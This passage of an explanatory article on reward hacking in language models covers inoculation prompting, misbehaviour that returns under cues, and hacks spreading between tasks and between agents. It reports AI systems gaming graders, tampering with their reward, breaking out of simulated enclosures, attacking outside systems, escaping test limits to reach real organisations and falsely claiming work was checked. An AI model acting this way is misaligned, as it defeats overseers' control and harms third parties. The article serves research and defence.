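2. The model attempts the task with that line in its prompt, and the grader scores the attempts as usual.
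3. Training reinforces the high-scoring attempts, including the hacks, with the same line still in the prompt.
4. Developers leave the line out when they test or release the model.

The method cut the spread from reward hacking to other misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent. Anthropic has since started using it to train Claude.

MacDiarmid and colleagues think that permitting the hack in the prompt works by breaking an association. Before reinforcement learning, a model is trained on a great deal of human writing in which people who cheat also lie and do other harm. If it is then rewarded for cheating against the user's wishes, it may become more like those people in general. If the prompt permits the hack, the same code follows instructions, and training is less likely to change anything else about the model. The result fits this explanation, since the model still learns to hack but the hack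 no longer counts as cheating. Rogero cautions, however, that nobody understands the mechanism well.

The third step matters. The researchers also trained a model on records of attempts, adding the permission only after the attempts had been collected. That model still became misaligned, especially when it worked as an agent.

Even when inoculation works, it mainly limits the spread of hacking to other tasks. Despite the results in *Countdown-Code*, a developer who also wants fewer hacks on the coding task should still fix the grader or penalise the hacks.

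### Behaviour that returns with the right cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such remedies remove the misbehaviour or only hide it. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. The standard example is a model trained to write insecure code without disclosing it, which then praises Nazis and gives dangerous medical advice. They applied a remedy, asked the model open-ended questions such as how to make a quick buck, and then asked again with a prompt that resembled the training data.

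| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, similar prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code first, then 10,000 good chats | Near zero | 0.41% |

In three of the four rows, the cue was only a request to write the answer as a piece of Python text, and in the teaching row it was a note that the answer was for a class. Diluting the bad data therefore did much less than the ordinary test suggested, but following it with a lot of good data worked fairly well.

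Inoculation had the same weakness. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Hitler's biography, under a prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that prompt, seven of the ten resulting models gave their name as Hitler at most 1 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for models trained without inoculation. When the researchers restored the prompt, the rate was close to 100 percent. The persona also returned in some models when the prompt was "When roleplaying, be funny!" or an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters.

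On this evidence, an instruction such as "never cheat on the tests" might cue an inoculated model to act on the permission it was trained with. But these experiments are probably a worst case, because they used supervised training on answers the model hadn't written, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, the exact training prompt produced 11.6 percent misaligned answers instead of 21.6 percent, and a prompt with the opposite meaning produced none. Including written reasoning in the training data also cut the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4 to 3.1 percent.

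Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation also works better on reward hacking because models associate reward hacking with evil less strongly than they do insecure code or Hitler. They did not test this with reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how much conditional misbehaviour remains in a model like Claude.

It is hard to guess which prompts will revive the suppressed behaviour, but there has been some progress. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the most effective ones put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produced. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than its wording did, so a developer could use it to choose which prompts to test. A company that rents the model can't see its internal states, but on a narrow task it usually has one fixed prompt, which it can test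 thoroughly. It has particular reason to do so if the task is coding, because much of the hacking in training happens on coding tasks.

### From minor harm to serious harm

Another experiment tested whether a model that learns harmless hacks will also commit harmful ones. The researchers had a language model write 8,993 short scenarios. Each one includes how the reward is calculated, the available commands and a clear statement that the hack is forbidden. In one, a drone inspects a warehouse after a fire and earns a point for every hot spot it records. It can cheat by lighting new fires with a welding torch and then deleting the torch from its log.

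In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 example answers to scenarios where a hack did minor harm, such as sending an unwanted phone notification. Its rate of successful hacking then rose from 28 to 78 percent on scenarios where a hack did serious harm and the model had to evade oversight. In a separate run, the training scenarios had no oversight, and hacking that required evading oversight still rose from 23 to 50 percent. In the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, the first increase was smaller and the second was almost absent.

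The scenarios are all synthetic and have the same structure, so the model may have learned a procedure for this format (read the scoring rule, find the loophole, choose the commands) and applied it to scenarios with worse content. The prompts also make the loophole far more obvious than it would be in a real job. Human checkers found that 22 of 25 hackable scenarios worked as intended. That is good enough, because faults in the other 12 percent could not produce a rise of 50 percentage points.

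This is therefore weak evidence that hacking spreads to unrelated work, but better evidence about what happens when the stakes of a narrow task change. For example, a company might tolerate small hacks in internal scripts, train its agent on the results, and then use it to write software for infusion pumps. The format would stay the same while the potential harm increased, much as in the experiment.

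### Eighty faulty environments

In 2026, Anthropic ran a larger and more realistic test, training a model the size of its Opus models on 80 real training environments (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Models had hacked some of these environments in earlier training runs, and reviewers had found the others to be hackable. Anthropic wanted to see what model it might have produced if it had not tried to remove such faults.

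The researchers then tested the model in simulations where another language model imitated the tools, so nothing real could be damaged. The model broke out of its simulated enclosure and attacked simulated systems belonging to outsiders. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons when a grader rewarded that. In one simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered an attack and stopped for ethical reasons. The model checked that the target appeared to be real, then went ahead with the attack.

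The same model made no unauthorised attacks before it was trained on faulty environments. Anthropic's public models, which go through extensive reinforcement learning on better-checked environments, did not misbehave to the same degree. Reinforcement learning alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the misbehaviour, although the public models differ in other ways too.

When there was no clear grader, or misconduct could not raise the score, the model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or of sabotaging research. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, by contrast, sabotaged work without being rewarded for it. The newer model seems to have learned a general willingness to do whatever a grader rewards. This is less alarming than general malice but harder to spot, because it would appear on narrow tasks with an automatic score and not in ordinary tests of a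 model's values.

### The objection that researchers caused the problem

These experiments all produced hacking on purpose. MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model about the hacks, the study with the fire-drone scenarios trained its model on examples of successful hacking, and Anthropic chose environments it knew were faulty. A sceptic can reasonably say that a developer who tries to prevent hacking will have much less of it, perhaps too little to spread to other tasks.

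In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code. Some training environments mentioned a reviewer, but the model had begun writing these notes on tasks that didn't. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of its environments for faults such as hackable rewards and broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms.

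OpenAI reports similar behaviour in several frontier models, which reasoned explicitly, partway through training, about what their grader would reward. Rogero describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research which found that o3 favoured what the grader would reward over a person's instructions when the two conflicted, and did so more as training went on.

So habits learned from one grader do spread during real training, without anyone intending it. But addressing an absent reviewer is much less serious than attacking another company's computers. Most of the spread observed in real development has been mild, and most of the severe cases come from deliberate experiments.

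There is little evidence on how the amount of hacking in training affects its spread to other tasks. Anthropic compared a model trained on known faults with models whose training it had tried to clean, which doesn't show how much harm a few percent of faulty environments would do. Dubiński and colleagues found that insecure code could make up as little as 5 percent of the training data and still produce misbehaviour when the prompt resembled it. If hacking works the same way, keeping it rare in training would reduce the problem without eliminating it. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment.

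### Agents that left their tests

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also had a narrow task, a cybersecurity test. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, and that they seemed to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. Nobody had asked them to do anything beyond the test, and they attacked Hugging Face to get a better score on it.

The models' earlier behavior suggests that training had encouraged this. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had been exploiting an internal software system for more than two months, first passing messages to each other and later using an administrator's powers. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed. It fixed the faults and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. If those exploits helped the models score well, training would have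 reinforced them. This is plausible but unproven, because checking it would take a second training run without the exploits.

Anthropic's models have also acted outside their tests. Nolan (2026) reported in July that the models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In each case the prompt said there was no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it.

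Such behaviour was very rare. The first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000 records searched, or roughly one in 23,500. A company that tested its own agent a few thousand times would probably never see it. The overall rate was low because the situation seldom arose. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

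The evidence that reward hacking caused these incidents is weaker. Anthropic found no single root cause, and one of the main faults, a tendency to explain away signs that the targets were real, did not increase during reinforcement learning. The models acted recklessly to complete a narrow task, but they never pursued any other goal or tried to hide what they had done.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The tasks were narrow as written, but the models' actions were not bounded because they could reach any computer on the internet.

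### Hacks that spread by copying

A model can also pick up a hack from another agent without training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, a study by researchers at Meta and Duke University, had clean models write programs after reading a teammate's work on other tasks. The teammate was a small model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning. After seeing ten of the teammate's passing programs, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 84.9 percent of its own submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4 percent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent.

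GPT-5.5 was less resistant to hacking than it first appeared. When the researchers let it retry problems it had failed on the first attempt, it hacked on 24.9 percent of them. Hacks also passed from one model to another through plans written in plain language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hacked on none of the problems when it followed a clean model's plans, and on 10 to 14 percent when it followed the hacking model's.

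The study works out when a hack will spread through a chain of agents, each of which reads k passing programs from the one before. Suppose a small share x of those programs are hacks. The chance that an agent sees one is about kx. Let θ be the chance that it then submits a working hack of its own, and u its chance of passing honestly. Hacks make up about kxθ/u of the next set of passing programs, so each step multiplies the share by

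R = kθ/u.

If k is 5 and θ is 0.12, an agent that solves 90 percent of its tasks has an R of 0.67, and a 1 percent share of hacks falls to about 0.13 percent after five steps. On harder tasks, where the agent solves only 40 percent, R is 1.5 and the share rises to about 7.6 percent, because there are too few honest solutions to dilute the hacks as they do on easier tasks. In some of the hard chains, the hacks also picked up comments justifying them, which made later agents more likely to copy them.

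Here too the researchers planted the first hacker, and its programs were the only examples the next agent saw. When a team combined work from several agents and at least one clean agent had passed, almost no hacks remained. A separate reviewing model blocked most hacks but also rejected some sound programs. Most reviewers let more hacks through when told the program had passed its tests, so a company should withhold that result from them.

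### What a company's own use can change

Agents copy hacks from one another through shared files, and a company can stop this by removing the hacked code. The other kinds of spread happen through training, so a rented model with fixed parameters does not become more dishonest because its users tolerate a few hacks. Any wider habit the model has was already there when the supplier released it.

That changes if the company trains the model on its own records. If it kept every session that passed the tests, and 2 percent of those were hacks, it would reward the hacks along with the honest work. The mixture would be much like the ones that looked clean on ordinary tests in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. Running held-out tests on the sessions before training would remove many of the hacks.

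Even a company that never retrains the model has to consider the model's other uses. In the earlier example, coding hacks cost $10,000 a month. Suppose the same model also reviews 500 contracts a month, falsely claims to have checked clauses in 1 percent of them, and is caught one time in five. If each missed case costs $20,000, the company loses $80,000 a month that its coding records would not show. This is eight times the loss from coding, even though the hacking rate is half as high.
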